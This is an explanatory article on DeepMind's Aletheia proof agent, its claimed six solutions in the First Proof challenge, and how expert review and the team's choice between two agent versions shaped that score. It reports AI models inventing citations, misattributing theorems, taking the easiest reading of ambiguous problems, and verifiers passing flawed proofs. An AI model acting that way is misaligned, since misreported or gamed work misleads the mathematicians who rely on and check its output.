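# Aletheia's six solved problems in the First Proof mathematics challenge of February 2026

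## The First Proof challenge and the claim made for Aletheia

In February 2026 a team at Google DeepMind reported that its mathematics agent Aletheia had solved six of the ten problems in First Proof, a challenge that eleven mathematicians drew from their own unpublished research. Aletheia writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and it runs on Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model for long reasoning tasks. The organisers released the problems on 5 February and their own solutions late on 13 February, so anyone attempting the problems had a little over a week.

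In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) state that the agent autonomously solved Problems 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10 "according to majority expert assessments". The score is a best-of-2, as the team ran the agent on two different base models and then chose one preferred solution per problem. They admit that this choice drew on their own expertise. Neither version solved all six by itself. The experts the team consulted agreed on five of the problems and split on Problem 8, where five of seven called the proof correct. Both versions returned no solution on Problems 1, 3, 4 and 6.

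No independent panel validated any of this. The DeepMind team chose the experts, some of whom were partly affiliated with Google. The challenge's organisers neither enforced rules nor marked solutions in the first batch, as Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) write in *First Proof Second Batch*. They list the autonomy of the first-batch systems as "not verified", and the only check on correctness as informal consensus among mathematicians on Zulip, an online discussion forum. So "six of ten" is the developer's own result, backed by opinions that the developer collected, and not an independently graded score. The result may still be correct, and the team published the raw prompts and outputs for others to read.

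### Who set the challenge, and why

Every organiser except Rachel Ward of the University of Texas at Austin contributed one of the ten problems. The group of eleven met to plan the project at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in early December 2025. It took no funding to design or run the test, and its members state that none of them worked for or advised an AI company during it. The name comes from baking, where the first proof is when the whole batch of dough ferments before the baker divides it into loaves. The organisers meant the ten problems as a trial from which they could later develop a proper benchmark.

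In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) take for granted that AI tools already help mathematicians search the literature, check manuscripts and write code. They wanted to know how well the systems could answer research questions "on their own, without an expert in the loop", and they thought that the tests then in use could not measure this.

Most of those tests used contest problems. In 2025 a version of Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the best-known contest for school pupils. But contest problems are designed to have neat solutions that can be found within a few hours, and First Proof's organisers call contests an artificial domain, remote from what researchers do.

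Benchmarks with harder questions had other defects. FrontierMath, a collection of several hundred expert-level problems, requires a final answer that is a whole number or a symbolic expression, so that a computer can mark it. This format is also convenient for companies training models on such questions, but a correct number is no evidence of a correct argument. Most of the problems are also private, and OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, has access to some of them. RealMath gathers its questions automatically from recent papers and also uses only short answers. IMProofBench requires proofs, which human experts check fully, but its questions are private.

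The organisers were also somewhat irritated with the AI industry. *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* (Howlett, 2026), in Scientific American, reported that AI systems often found forgotten proofs in the literature and presented them as new. Daniel Spielman of Yale, one of the organisers, complained to Howlett that people at the companies wrote almost all the papers about language models in mathematics: "It comes across as a bit of an advertisement." The organisers devised the challenge partly in response to such papers, and the Aletheia report is also a paper of this kind.

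### How the organisers chose the problems

Their central idea was to use questions that had come up naturally in a mathematician's own work, that the mathematician had since solved, and whose solutions were not yet online. Over a few weeks they tried roughly twenty candidates on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 Pro and, once OpenAI had released it, GPT-5.2 Pro. They kept ten, on four conditions:

- the model had not turned up an existing answer that the author did not know about;
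- a one-page statement was enough for the model to restate the question in its own terms;
- the author agreed to release a human proof of the right length by the set date;
- no organiser supplied more than one problem.

The organisers could include a problem even if the models solved it. They tried extra questions to find the limit of what the models could do, and some of the problems they kept turned out to be within that limit.

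Each human proof ran to roughly five pages or less. The organisers attribute this limit to the technical constraints of the AI systems then available to the public. As a result, many of the ten problems are too slight to publish alone. Most are lemmas, which are statements that a mathematician proves as steps towards a larger theorem, and the organisers judged the larger theorems to be out of the systems' reach at the time. They describe their sample as drawn from the "true distribution" of questions on which mathematicians are working. That description is generous, because the set leaves out every question with a long proof or a long statement.

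They acknowledge that First Proof also leaves out the earlier stages of research, in which mathematicians decide which questions deserve an answer and often have to invent the concepts needed to ask them. Their example is the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes. Grigori Perelman proved it, but only after William Thurston had found a new way to think about such shapes and Richard Hamilton had devised an equation for how they change. First Proof tests only the last stage, finding a proof when the question and the framework already exist.

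### The ten problems

The table gives each problem in simplified form, with the answer from the official solutions that Abouzaid and colleagues added to their paper as an appendix in March 2026.

| No. | Field | Contributor | The question in plain terms | Official answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stochastic analysis | Martin Hairer | The Φ⁴₃ measure is a probability distribution over very rough random fields in three dimensions. Add one fixed smooth function to every field. Do the old and new distributions agree on which events have probability zero? | No |
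| 2 | Representation theory | Paul Nelson | Start from a representation of a group of (n+1)×(n+1) matrices. Can a single function attached to it make a certain integral finite and nonzero for every suitable representation of the n×n group? | Yes |
| 3 | Algebraic combinatorics | Lauren Williams | Is there a random process on arrangements of particles whose long-run probabilities match a given ratio of polynomials, without rules that simply copy those polynomials? | Yes: particles on a ring that displace one another |
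| 4 | Roots of polynomials | Nikhil Srivastava | A score for polynomials with real roots falls as the roots crowd together. When a standard operation combines two such polynomials, is the score of the result at least the sum of the two scores? | Yes |
| 5 | Algebraic topology | Andrew Blumberg | Define a way of sorting objects with a finite group of symmetries into layers, and find a test for the layer from the parts that the symmetries leave fixed. | A definition and a test, with proof |
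| 6 | Spectral graph theory | Daniel Spielman | Does every network contain a large set of vertices with only weak connections among themselves, relative to the whole network? | Yes |
| 7 | Lattices in Lie groups | Shmuel Weinberger | Take a uniform lattice, a type of discrete symmetry group, that contains an element of order two. Can it be the fundamental group of a closed manifold whose universal cover looks like a point to rational homology? | No |
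| 8 | Symplectic geometry | Mohammed Abouzaid | A surface in four-dimensional space consists of flat pieces of a special kind ("Lagrangian"), with four meeting at every corner. Is there always a way to smooth it that keeps it Lagrangian? | Yes |
| 9 | Tensor analysis | Joe Kileel | Someone has rescaled blocks of numbers computed from n matrices. Can polynomial equations, of a degree that does not grow with n, detect whether the scale factors have a simple product form? | Yes |
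| 10 | Numerical linear algebra | Tamara Kolda | Explain how to solve a very large system of equations, which arises from fitting a model to incomplete data, by an efficient step-by-step method. | A preconditioned conjugate gradient method, with costs |

Problem 6 is the easiest to state in full. If we assign a number to every vertex of a network, we can square the difference between the numbers at the two ends of each edge and add up the squares. Spielman calls a set S of vertices ε-light if, whatever numbers we assign, the edges inside S contribute at most a fraction ε of the total. When ε is zero, S can have no internal edges. The question is whether there is a positive constant c such that every network with n vertices has, for every ε between 0 and 1, an ε-light set of at least cεn vertices.

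Spielman's proof shows that c = 1/42 works. It builds S one vertex at a time while controlling both a "barrier" that blows up if the internal edges of S come too close to a ceiling and a measure of how strongly S connects to the rest of the network. At each step, more than half of the remaining vertices would keep the connection measure under control and at least half would do so for the barrier, so at least one vertex would do both. The ceiling starts at ε/2 and rises by 21/n with each addition, so after εn/42 additions it reaches ε, as the definition requires. Spielman found the lemma while working on a 2015 paper but left it out because the main results did not need it.

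Feng and colleagues point out that Weinberger presented Problem 7 as an open problem in a 2023 book, before solving it with Sylvain Cappell and Min Yan.

Eight of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, which a system could guess. Problems 5 and 10 ask for a construction or a method. All ten have to be judged on the argument, and a sound argument can look nothing like the official one, so a human expert would have to read every answer. The organisers declined to call the set a benchmark for this reason, and because it had too few questions and no fixed marking scheme. Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* reports that the organisers later found some of the submitted solutions nearly impossible to vet.

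### What counted as a solution

The organisers gave their standard in the FAQ on the project's website. A model has answered a question if it autonomously produces a proof that meets the "levels of rigor and scholarship prevailing in the mathematics literature". The model "should not rely on human input for any mathematical idea or content", or for help isolating the core of the problem. Citations should give precise statement numbers and refer to peer-reviewed articles or arXiv preprints.

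This settles the clear cases, such as when a mathematician invalidates the test by suggesting a lemma to the model. It is less clear whether the test is still valid if a reader asks the model to spell out a step, as referees routinely ask human authors to do, or if a person runs the model many times and submits the best attempt. Feng and colleagues argue that a request for clarification might be harmless in itself, but that only an expert would know which step to ask about on problems this hard. They found nothing in the rules against submitting the best of several attempts, which their own best-of-2 did on a small scale, but they thought it could give a huge advantage unrelated to the AI's ability.

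They also had to define "correct", and took it to mean publishable after minor revisions, within the normal range of peer review. They say that many of Aletheia's proofs don't meet the organisers' citation rule as written, but they think the proofs meet the looser citation standards of the published literature.

### Contamination

A problem is contaminated if its answer is in a model's training data or in something the model can look up. Such a problem tests memory or search instead of the ability to prove something. The organisers let the systems search the internet freely, as a working mathematician would, so they guarded against contamination by posting only encrypted copies of the answers before the deadline.

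That protection was incomplete for Problem 1. Hairer had earlier posted a very short proof sketch in a note on his homepage, and in the organisers' own trials a model quoted the note as if it contained the full proof. The leak did not affect Aletheia's score, because the agent returned nothing on Problem 1.

Three of the six problems that Aletheia is said to have solved are closely related to earlier papers. Kileel describes Problem 9 as the fourth-order version of a third-order theorem that he and two co-authors published in 2024, and says that a model which found and understood that paper would have a head start. Kolda saw a model solve Problem 10 with an idea that was new to her, then ran a keyword search and found the main idea in a 2016 preprint. Blumberg's own proof for Problem 5 follows the outline of a 2018 paper by Michael Hill and Carolyn Yarnall. None of these papers contains a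 finished answer to copy, so they are not contamination in the strict sense. They do make it harder to tell whether a model solved a problem or found the right paper to adapt, a distinction that Abouzaid and colleagues acknowledge is difficult to make.

A less visible risk came from the organisers' own trials, because the organisers had to show the questions to the companies' models before release. They switched off the option that lets a company train on a user's chats, but Google still kept the queries for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. As the organisers read the terms of service, OpenAI may keep a chat longer once it has removed the link to the user, and Google may keep one for up to three years if a human reviewer has seen it. Only Google's retention periods matter for Aletheia. The risk looks small because the organisers tried to keep their proofs private throughout, so a stored chat would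 have revealed a question and a model's attempt at it, not the official answer. Their last trials, on 4 and 5 February, were also so close to the release that seeing those chats early would have gained very little time.

The official solutions went online at the deadline, 11:59 p.m. Pacific time on 13 February. The DeepMind team did not have internal permission to publish before then, so it e-mailed its solutions privately to the organisers at 11:07 p.m. It made them public on 18 February, and Abouzaid confirmed in the same online thread that they had existed before the deadline. The timing rules out copying from the official proofs but not help from other people's attempts, because the organisers had invited everyone to share results online during the week.

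## How Aletheia produces and checks a proof

Aletheia is a harness, a program that splits work between many calls to a language model, in this case Gemini, and checks the results. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes three "subagents", the generator, the verifier and the reviser, each of which makes its own series of calls.

### The loop

The generator receives the problem and returns a candidate solution. The verifier reads the candidate and returns one of three verdicts, shown in a flowchart in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026). If the verdict is "correct", the candidate becomes the final output. If it is "minor fixes needed", the reviser takes the problem and the candidate and returns an amended version, which goes back to the verifier. If it is "critically flawed", the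 generator starts again from the problem. If the verifier approves no candidate within the number of attempts that the team set in advance, Aletheia returns no solution.

Aletheia does all of this in ordinary prose. Google's earlier systems AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof used formal languages, in which a computer can check every step mechanically. Aletheia's verifier is only another set of calls to Gemini, so a proof that it approves may still be wrong. But Feng and colleagues argue that on most research frontiers, formal systems could not yet be used even to state the questions that interest mathematicians.

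Google did not invent the basic design. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang had already shown in 2025 that a hand-built loop of solver and verifier could raise GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 4 to gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. *Turing Agent* (2026) lists several later agents that extend the design, including Danus, which runs many workers in parallel. The workers share a store of claims that a separate language-model verifier has reviewed.

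The team built Aletheia on the observation that a model often catches its own mistakes when it gets a suitable prompt and the finished answer is separated from the reasoning that led to it. Feng and colleagues offer two possible explanations and do not choose between them. Training may reward a model for guessing or bluffing. Or the long chain of reasoning may act as misleading evidence, so that a false step looks much more likely to be true to a model that has just produced pages leading up to it than to one that reads the step without them. Neither explanation gives any reason to expect the verifier to catch errors that come from gaps in the model's knowledge, because the verifier has the same gaps.

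### Search and invented citations

Research proofs rely on published theorems, and a model working from memory sometimes makes these up. The team asked a model without internet access about the pretzel knot P(−3, 5, 13). The model based its proof on Theorem 3.1 of a nonexistent paper, which it attributed to Livingston and Naik and cited with a journal, volume and page numbers.

The model still invented citations when it had internet access, so the team had to train it extensively to use Google Search and browse the web. Citations with invented titles or authors then became much rarer. The remaining errors were subtler, since a quick search can expose an invented title but a reader has to read the cited paper to discover a misquoted theorem. In one answer, the trained model attributed a "classical result" about prime factors to a 1976 paper by Galambos, which exists but does not contain the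 result.

The team also let the model run Python code. This reduced calculation errors only slightly, which the team takes as a sign that Gemini was already good at the calculations involved.

### What more computation bought

Inference-time computation is the computation a model does while answering a question, rather than during training. Deep Think can use more of it by exploring more ideas in parallel. To measure the effect, the team gave Deep Think each problem once at each level of computation, without tools, and had human experts grade the answers.

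One of the two tests was the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench, which has 30 problems similar in style and difficulty to Olympiad problems. Scores rose as the team increased computation by orders of magnitude, and then levelled off. The January 2026 version of Deep Think needed about a hundredth as much computation as the July 2025 version to reach the same score. With a very large amount of computation, it also solved Problem 6 of the 2025 Olympiad, which the gold-medal version had failed to solve, although by then the problem had been public for six months.

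The other test was FutureMath Basic, Google's internal set of doctoral-level exercises. More computation helped here too, but unevenly, and the scores stayed far lower. Mathematicians who assessed the model found that its mistakes and hallucinations made it less useful for the longer arguments that research requires. The team concluded that more computation alone would not be enough and began adapting the system for research.

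In the table, the two Deep Think scores and Aletheia's overall score on FutureMath Basic are approximate readings from Luong and Mirrokni's published charts.

| Test | Deep Think (January 2026), highest score | Aletheia, all problems | Aletheia, answered problems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench Advanced | about 90% | 93% | 96% (29 of 30 answered) |
| FutureMath Basic | about 38% | about 46% | over 82% (fewer than 60% answered) |

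The gain was larger on the exercises than on the Olympiad problems, where there was little room for improvement. The team reports that Aletheia beat Deep Think even where Deep Think used more computation. The team cannot fix Aletheia's computation in advance because the number of rounds varies from problem to problem.

On 11 February, Feng and colleagues first reported IMO-ProofBench scores of 95.1% overall and 98.3% on answered problems. The March version of their paper has the lower figures in the table and adds a score of 95% for Aletheia on the newer February base model. The benchmark has 30 problems, and the correction amounts to less than full marks on one of them.

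As an example of the level of difficulty, one FutureMath exercise gives each of N items one of q colours, where q is at least 3. Colourings in which many pairs of items share a colour get more weight, and a number β controls how much more. When β is small, colourings with equal shares of every colour dominate the total weight. The task is to find the largest β at which they still dominate as N grows without limit.

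Aletheia used standard theorems from probability to turn this into a question about the colour shares p₁, …, p_q. The dominant colourings are those that maximise

F(p) = (β/2) Σ pₖ² − Σ pₖ log pₖ.

The first sum is largest when one colour has the whole share, and the second part of the formula is largest when the shares are equal. Aletheia then argued that the only other kind of mix that could maximise the formula has one large share and q−1 equal small ones. The two mixes give the same value when the large share is (q−1)/q, which gives β = 2(q−1)/(q−2) · log(q−1), or about 2.77 for three colours. Deep Think alone made negligible progress on the exercise.

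Aletheia cited a 2005 paper for the claim that no other mix could win, and did not prove it itself. This fits the team's general impression that the agent's successes come from clever technical manipulation or vast knowledge of the literature rather than what mathematicians would call genuine creativity.

### Abstention

Aletheia was designed to be able to leave problems unanswered, and it did so on more than 40% of the FutureMath exercises. In their First Proof report, Feng and colleagues call this self-filtering one of its main design principles. They consider reliability the biggest obstacle to wider use of AI in research mathematics, because experts have limited time to check proofs. They suspect that many researchers would accept a system that solves fewer problems if its answers were more often right.

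Aletheia's FutureMath scores work out to about 46 correct answers, roughly 10 wrong ones and more than 40 blanks per 100 exercises. If it had answered every exercise and still got only 46 right, readers would have 54 wrong answers to find instead of about 10.

Abstention can also keep a correct proof from the reader, since the verifier may reject one. The filter is useful only if most of the proofs the verifier accepts are correct, and on open problems in December 2025, most were not.

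### The Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind many unsolved problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists 1,179 of them. Between 2 and 9 December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Aletheia on all 700 problems that the site then marked as open. They report the results in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026).

| Stage | Number |
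|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia returned as potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that the mathematicians could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct on the question that Erdős meant to ask | 13 |
| New, as far as the team could tell | 4 |

More than two thirds of the graded answers were therefore fundamentally flawed, although the verifier had passed them. The verifier still saved work, because the team could not have read answers to all 700 problems. But about one in fifteen of the graded answers was usable.

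Fifty answers were valid but solved a version of the problem that Erdős did not intend, often a trivial one. This was partly because the team had not given Aletheia the definitions on Bloom's site, and because some problems contained copying errors or had been wrong in Erdős's own papers. But Feng and colleagues also noticed that when a question is ambiguous, the model tends to choose the reading that is easiest to answer, even if an expert would see at once that it was not the intended one.

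Five of the 13 usable answers pointed to solutions already in the literature. In four more, Aletheia produced its own proof, and the team later found that someone else had solved the problem before. One of these problems, Erdős-397, was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 selection test for China's Olympiad team. Another, Erdős-1089, had been answered in a passing remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have known that it was an Erdős problem.

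This leaves Erdős-652, 654, 1040 and 1051 as new. The answer to 652 follows immediately from published theorems. Aletheia settled only part of 654 and part of 1040, and it also returned a wrong argument for another part of each.

In Problem 654, Erdős asked whether, among n points in the plane with no four on a circle, some point must have almost n different distances to the others. The correct part of Aletheia's answer is a counterexample, which shows that the answer is no. Aletheia placed points on the vertical axis at plus and minus powers of 3, and on the horizontal axis at plus and minus powers of 2. Four of them could lie on one circle only if a power of 3 equalled a power of 2, which is impossible for the powers used. Each point is equally far from any two mirror-image points on the other axis, so it has fewer than ¾n different distances to the others.

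The count of new solutions peaked at nine. It fell because the team and outside experts kept finding earlier work, not because they found errors in the proofs. Checking whether a solution was already known and whether it answered the intended question took longer than any other step. Even when the team found no sign in the logs that Aletheia had looked up a proof, they could not rule out that the model had absorbed it in training, a danger they call "subconscious plagiarism".

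Feng and colleagues think the problems Aletheia resolved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. Their experts judged that none of the four new solutions would make a research paper by itself.

### Erdős-1051

The most substantial of the four is Erdős-1051, which later served as the unit for measuring Aletheia's computation on First Proof. It concerns whole numbers a₁ < a₂ < a₃ < … that grow very fast: from some point on, aₙ is at least c^(2ⁿ), for some fixed c greater than 1. An example is 4, 16, 256, 65,536, …, where each number is the square of the one before. Is the sum

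1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + 1/(a₃a₄) + …

always irrational?

Aletheia proved that the sum is irrational. Suppose instead that it is a fraction p/q. Dropping finitely many terms from the start changes the sum by a fraction, so we can assume that every aₙ is at least 2. Let Pₙ be the product a₁a₂…aₙ, and let Rₙ be the tail of the sum that starts with the term 1/(aₙaₙ₊₁). The argument then has four steps.

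1. Multiply Rₙ by qPₙ. The denominators of all the earlier terms divide Pₙ, so the result is a whole number. It is also positive, so it is at least 1. The tail Rₙ can therefore never be smaller than 1/(qPₙ).
2. A short calculation shows that Rₙ₊₁ is at most 1/aₙ₊₁. Together with step 1, this implies that aₙ₊₁ is at most (3/2)qPₙ, which limits how suddenly the sequence can jump. It follows that the 2ⁿ-th root of aₙ settles down to a limit L, and the growth condition makes L greater than 1.
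3. For large n, then, aₙ is roughly L^(2ⁿ). Multiplying these together makes Pₙ roughly L^(2·2ⁿ). The tail Rₙ is close to its first term, 1/(aₙaₙ₊₁), which is roughly 1/L^(3·2ⁿ).
4. This is far smaller than 1/(qPₙ), which contradicts step 1. The sum cannot be a fraction.

Feng and colleagues call the problem "slightly non-trivial" and of mild wider interest. The proof's method, looking at the tail of a series, is classical, but they found no earlier human argument that had directly inspired the proof. Kevin Barreto, a co-author, later wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check it. Several mathematicians then worked with Aletheia and Deep Think to prove a more general theorem, which became a research paper.

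The proof above replaced the one Aletheia first returned in December. Five mathematicians graded the original, and four accepted it. The fifth marked it as incorrect because an important step appealed only to "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences". The graders still disagreed after an internal debate, so the team published a proof from another run. A similar disagreement about how much detail a proof needs later divided experts over Problem 8 of First Proof.

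### How much the loop adds

The other run had been part of a comparison between Aletheia and Deep Think, both using the same base model. The team gave Deep Think the 13 Erdős problems on which Aletheia had returned usable answers. Deep Think solved eight of them, including 1051, while using about twice as much computation per problem. This suggests that the loop helps, but the comparison favours Aletheia because it left out the problems on which Aletheia had failed.

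Aletheia had one clearer success before First Proof. Without human intervention, it worked out formulas for "eigenweights", a set of constants in arithmetic geometry, for three families of groups. It used methods from algebraic combinatorics that were unfamiliar to the mathematicians who had raised the question. A person wrote the paper, but its mathematics came from Aletheia. Deep Think failed on the same three prompts. Feng and colleagues stress that such successes are rare. The eigenweights paper came from a wider trial on research-level problems, and Aletheia made no progress on its own on most of them.

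### Later versions and what Google has not disclosed

The Erdős study used a Gemini base model from November 2025. The scores in the benchmark table come from the January 2026 model, which the team describes as substantially stronger. For First Proof, the team ran Aletheia once on the January model and once on the February model. The team had also improved the harness since December, but its report does not describe the changes. The failure rate on the Erdős problems is therefore a poor guide to Aletheia's performance in February, and outsiders cannot tell how much of any improvement came from the model and how much from the harness.

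Google has also disclosed little about how it built Gemini 3 Pro and its Deep Think mode, according to *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The paper on Aletheia does not state the limit on attempts and reports computation only in relative terms, so nobody outside Google can work out how much computation a proof took. Outsiders also cannot check the scores on FutureMath Basic, because it is an internal test.

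Outsiders could read the published proofs but not run the agent on new problems. Nature reported that Google had still not released Aletheia to the public in June 2026, when First Proof's second round admitted only publicly available models.

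## The February run: what the machine did and what people did

In February, the DeepMind team gave Aletheia the ten problems, passed its answers through one fixed checking prompt and read the results. Feng and colleagues write that there was "absolutely no human intervention" in generating the solutions. That claim is about how Aletheia produced each proof, but the score of six out of ten also depended on people, who decided which version of the agent to run on which problem and which of two answers to put forward.

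The team calls the run a limited study by Aletheia's own developers and says it does not represent Google's collective efforts on First Proof. The score therefore covers only this team's work, and other groups at Google may have done better or worse.

### Problem 5, from statement to finished proof

Aletheia A's answer to Problem 5 went through every stage of the process. The problem is three sentences long and asks for a definition, a theorem and a proof about objects with a finite group of symmetries. The team copied it unchanged from the organisers' file. Aletheia A then ran its loop of generating, verifying and revising, and returned a candidate solution that its own verifier had approved.

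The team next put the problem and the candidate into a template, the verification and extraction prompt, and sent it to Gemini 3 Deep Think. In the prompt, the team asked Deep Think to act as an expert reviewer for a top journal. Deep Think had to analyse the problem independently first and then go through the candidate line by line, looking for fallacies, unstated assumptions, miscalculations and a lack of rigour. It had to write a short critique, choose one of three verdicts and act on it:

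- **Correct** meant that the solution was "flawless, completely rigorous, and requires no changes". Deep Think only had to give its reasons briefly.
- **Wrong** meant that nobody could save the solution without rewriting its core approach. Deep Think had to explain the fatal flaw, and the team told it not to write a new solution.
- **Fixable** meant that the core approach was sound but the solution had minor errors, skipped necessary steps or was too informal. Deep Think had to write out a complete corrected version from start to finish.

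Deep Think marked the Problem 5 candidate as fixable and rewrote it as a paper of about four pages, with definitions, a main theorem, a lemma, a proof in two halves and five references. It wrote the paper in LaTeX, the typesetting language that mathematicians use, so nobody had to edit even the formatting. Mathematicians then judged the paper as it stood, without asking the model about points they did not understand.

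The team fixed the wording of the prompt in advance and used it for every problem. The prompt contains no mathematics specific to any of them, but it gives the organisers' standard for a solution, partly word for word, including the rule that citations should give precise statement numbers. Deep Think therefore had the organisers' requirements when it polished the answers. This is hard to count as mathematical help, since a human author can read a journal's instructions too.

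### What the extra check changed

Thirteen candidates reached this check, six from Aletheia A and seven from Aletheia B. Deep Think marked ten as correct, two as fixable and one as wrong.

The one it marked as wrong was an attempt by B at Problem 3. Aletheia's own verifier had approved the attempt, and only the extra check stopped it. The team's final results list no output from B on that problem, which makes it look as if the agent declined to answer. The team gives no expert opinion on the discarded attempt, so we don't know whether Deep Think was right to reject it.

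Both of the fixable candidates came from A. Experts accepted the repaired proof for Problem 5, but the repair failed on Problem 7. There, A's argument used a multiplication rule for the Euler characteristic, a number that topologists assign to a shape, without the finiteness conditions the rule requires. The organisers had warned of this fallacy in their comments on the problem. The correct verdict was "wrong", because the whole argument depended on the rule, but Deep Think rated the core approach as sound, and the rewritten proof still contained the error.

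Experts later accepted eight of the ten candidates that Deep Think had marked as correct, counting B's disputed proof for Problem 8. They rejected A's proof for Problem 8 as inadequate and B's solution to Problem 5 because B had misread the problem.

The check also missed breaches of a rule in the prompt. Aletheia A's proof for Problem 2 cites two papers by Jacquet, Piatetski-Shapiro and Shalika without saying which results it uses. Deep Think marked the proof flawless, and the team had to add the statement numbers in a remark. B's proof for Problem 7 cites a 55-page paper by Gennadi Kasparov in the same way. These small faults do not affect the mathematics. But a missing theorem number is much easier to spot than a false step, so a "correct" verdict from Deep Think is weak evidence of rigour.

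One reason may be that Deep Think had to judge each proof as a whole. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tested a comparable whole-proof check on 21 proofs, mostly of First Proof problems, that experts had classified as valid or invalid. The check found the errors in eight of the ten invalid proofs. The two it missed contained false mathematical claims that looked rigorous, in areas where the model's knowledge was limited.

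Sun instead had the model expand every step and state whether each fact in it came from the proof itself, the outside literature or trivial background knowledge. A proof passed only if every step did. This stricter method rejected all ten invalid proofs, but it also failed to confirm three of the eleven valid ones. A team that wants few invalid proofs would have to give up some valid ones, and losing one or two of only six answers would have been noticeable.

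The "fixable" option is risky because the team asked in the prompt for a journal-quality rewrite of the proof. If the underlying idea is false, such a rewrite removes the rough passages that might have made a human reader suspicious.

### Twelve candidates, nine accepted

The table shows the experts' final judgments of the candidates and which solution the team had named as its first choice before the deadline. On Problem 9, the first choice came from a third setting of the agent, called Af.

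| Problem | Aletheia A | Aletheia B | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct | A |
| 5 | Correct, after repair | Misread the question | A |
| 7 | Critically flawed, despite repair | Correct | B |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct according to five of seven experts | B |
| 9 | Correct | Correct | Af |
| 10 | Correct | Correct | B |
| 3 | No solution | Stopped by the extra check | None |
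| 1, 4, 6 | No solution | No solution | None |

Agent A solved four problems and Agent B solved five. The experts accepted nine of their twelve candidate solutions. Without the disputed proof for Problem 8, each agent solved four problems and the combined score falls from six to five.

Feng and colleagues call this a promising increase in accuracy over the December version of Aletheia. On the Erdős problems, fewer than a third of the answers that the mathematicians could grade were technically correct, compared with three quarters in First Proof. But twelve candidates are a small sample, and the problems were of a different kind. The First Proof organisers knew that each of their questions had a proof of about five pages, which nobody knew about the Erdős problems.

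The score depended partly on the team taking the better of two agents' answers. Both answers were right on Problems 2, 9 and 10, but only one was right on each of Problems 5, 7 and 8. Choosing by coin toss would have given an average of 4.5 correct answers out of six, and a one-in-eight chance of getting all six right.

It also helped that A and B never failed on the same problem. A failed on two of the six and B on one. If B's failure had been equally likely to be on any of the six, there would have been a one in three chance that A had failed on it too, limiting the best possible score to five.

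### The aborted setting and the late runs

The team's original plan for the run also included Aletheia Af, the same agent with its normal workflow overridden so that it had to spend more computation on generating a proof. The team started Af alongside A, but stopped it to save computing costs shortly after it produced solutions to Problems 2 and 9.

This left Problems 2 and 9 with two attempts each, one from A and one from Af. To keep to two attempts per problem, the team did not run B on them at first. It also held B back on Problem 5. On the evening of 13 February it ran B on all three, only to compare the agents later, and did not read the answers before the deadline.

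The two columns of the table do not quite match how the team chose its solutions. The Problem 9 proof that the team put forward came from neither A nor B. Problems 2 and 9 had three attempts each, counting the late runs. The extra attempts gave the team no advantage, since A and B were both right on these problems.

On Problem 5, the team chose A's solution when it was the only one anyone had read, so no expert had to recognise it as the better of two. If we toss a coin only where the team had two candidates to choose from, the average score is 5 rather than 4.5. By this count, human choice added about one problem to the score, and it mattered only on Problems 7 and 8.

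On Problem 7, the team was confident that A's proof was wrong. It suspected that B's was wrong too, but B's had arrived late and nobody had been able to check it properly, and the team made it the first choice. On Problem 8, quick reviews before the deadline had rated both proofs correct, and the team put B's forward. More careful reading later counted against A's. The experts made the right choice both times, but with much less information than the final table suggests.

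### What the e-mail proves

The team e-mailed its solutions to the organisers 52 minutes before the official answers were due to appear. It also sent an early version of its report, with a table of its first choices and its estimate of which solutions were correct.

That table matters as much as the proofs because the e-mail shows that the team had picked its preferred solutions before the official answers were out. Picking them afterwards would have been much easier, since anyone could then have seen that the answer to Problem 7 was "no" and the answer to Problem 8 was "yes", and could have read a proof of each.

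The e-mail did not settle whether the chosen proofs were correct. On 13 February the team estimated that it had solved five problems. It changed its mind about Problem 7 only after the official solutions were public, although the proof had not changed.

The team attached B's solution to Problem 10 under A's file name and left out A's solution, so the e-mail cannot show that A's solution existed before the deadline. A's solution is one of the nine that the experts accepted, but the omission does not affect the score, because B's solution was the first choice and the experts accepted it too.

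OpenAI reports in *First Proof submissions* (2026) that it shared its own attempts at midnight, a minute after the deadline. Aletheia's solutions became public only on 18 February, more than four days after the official ones, so outside readers have to rely on the e-mail as evidence of the timing. Feng and colleagues submitted their report on 24 February.

### How much computation the problems took

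Feng and colleagues report computation as a multiple of what Aletheia had used on Erdős-1051, the irrationality problem from December. Every First Proof solution used more than that. The comparison is rough because the team used different base models for the two studies, and a newer model may need more or less computation for the same work.

Problem 7 took far more computation than the rest, about ten times as much as the team had ever seen Aletheia use. The generator needed much longer to produce a candidate, and the candidates needed more rounds to get past the verifier. The team treats computation as a rough measure of how hard a problem is for the agent. That measure agrees with the human view of Problem 7, since Weinberger had listed it as an open problem.

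The extra computation did not make the answers reliable. Of the two proofs that used it, one was right and the other was critically flawed. A long search gives a fallible verifier more chances to make a mistake. Suppose that it approves a wrong proof one time in twenty. The risk of a false approval is 5% if the generator offers it one wrong proof, but the risk of at least one rises to about 64% if the generator offers it twenty. These numbers are only illustrative because the team has not published the verifier's error rate. Still, readers should probably be most careful with the proofs that took the agent the longest, and the team had learned from experience to distrust solutions as complex as those for Problem 7.

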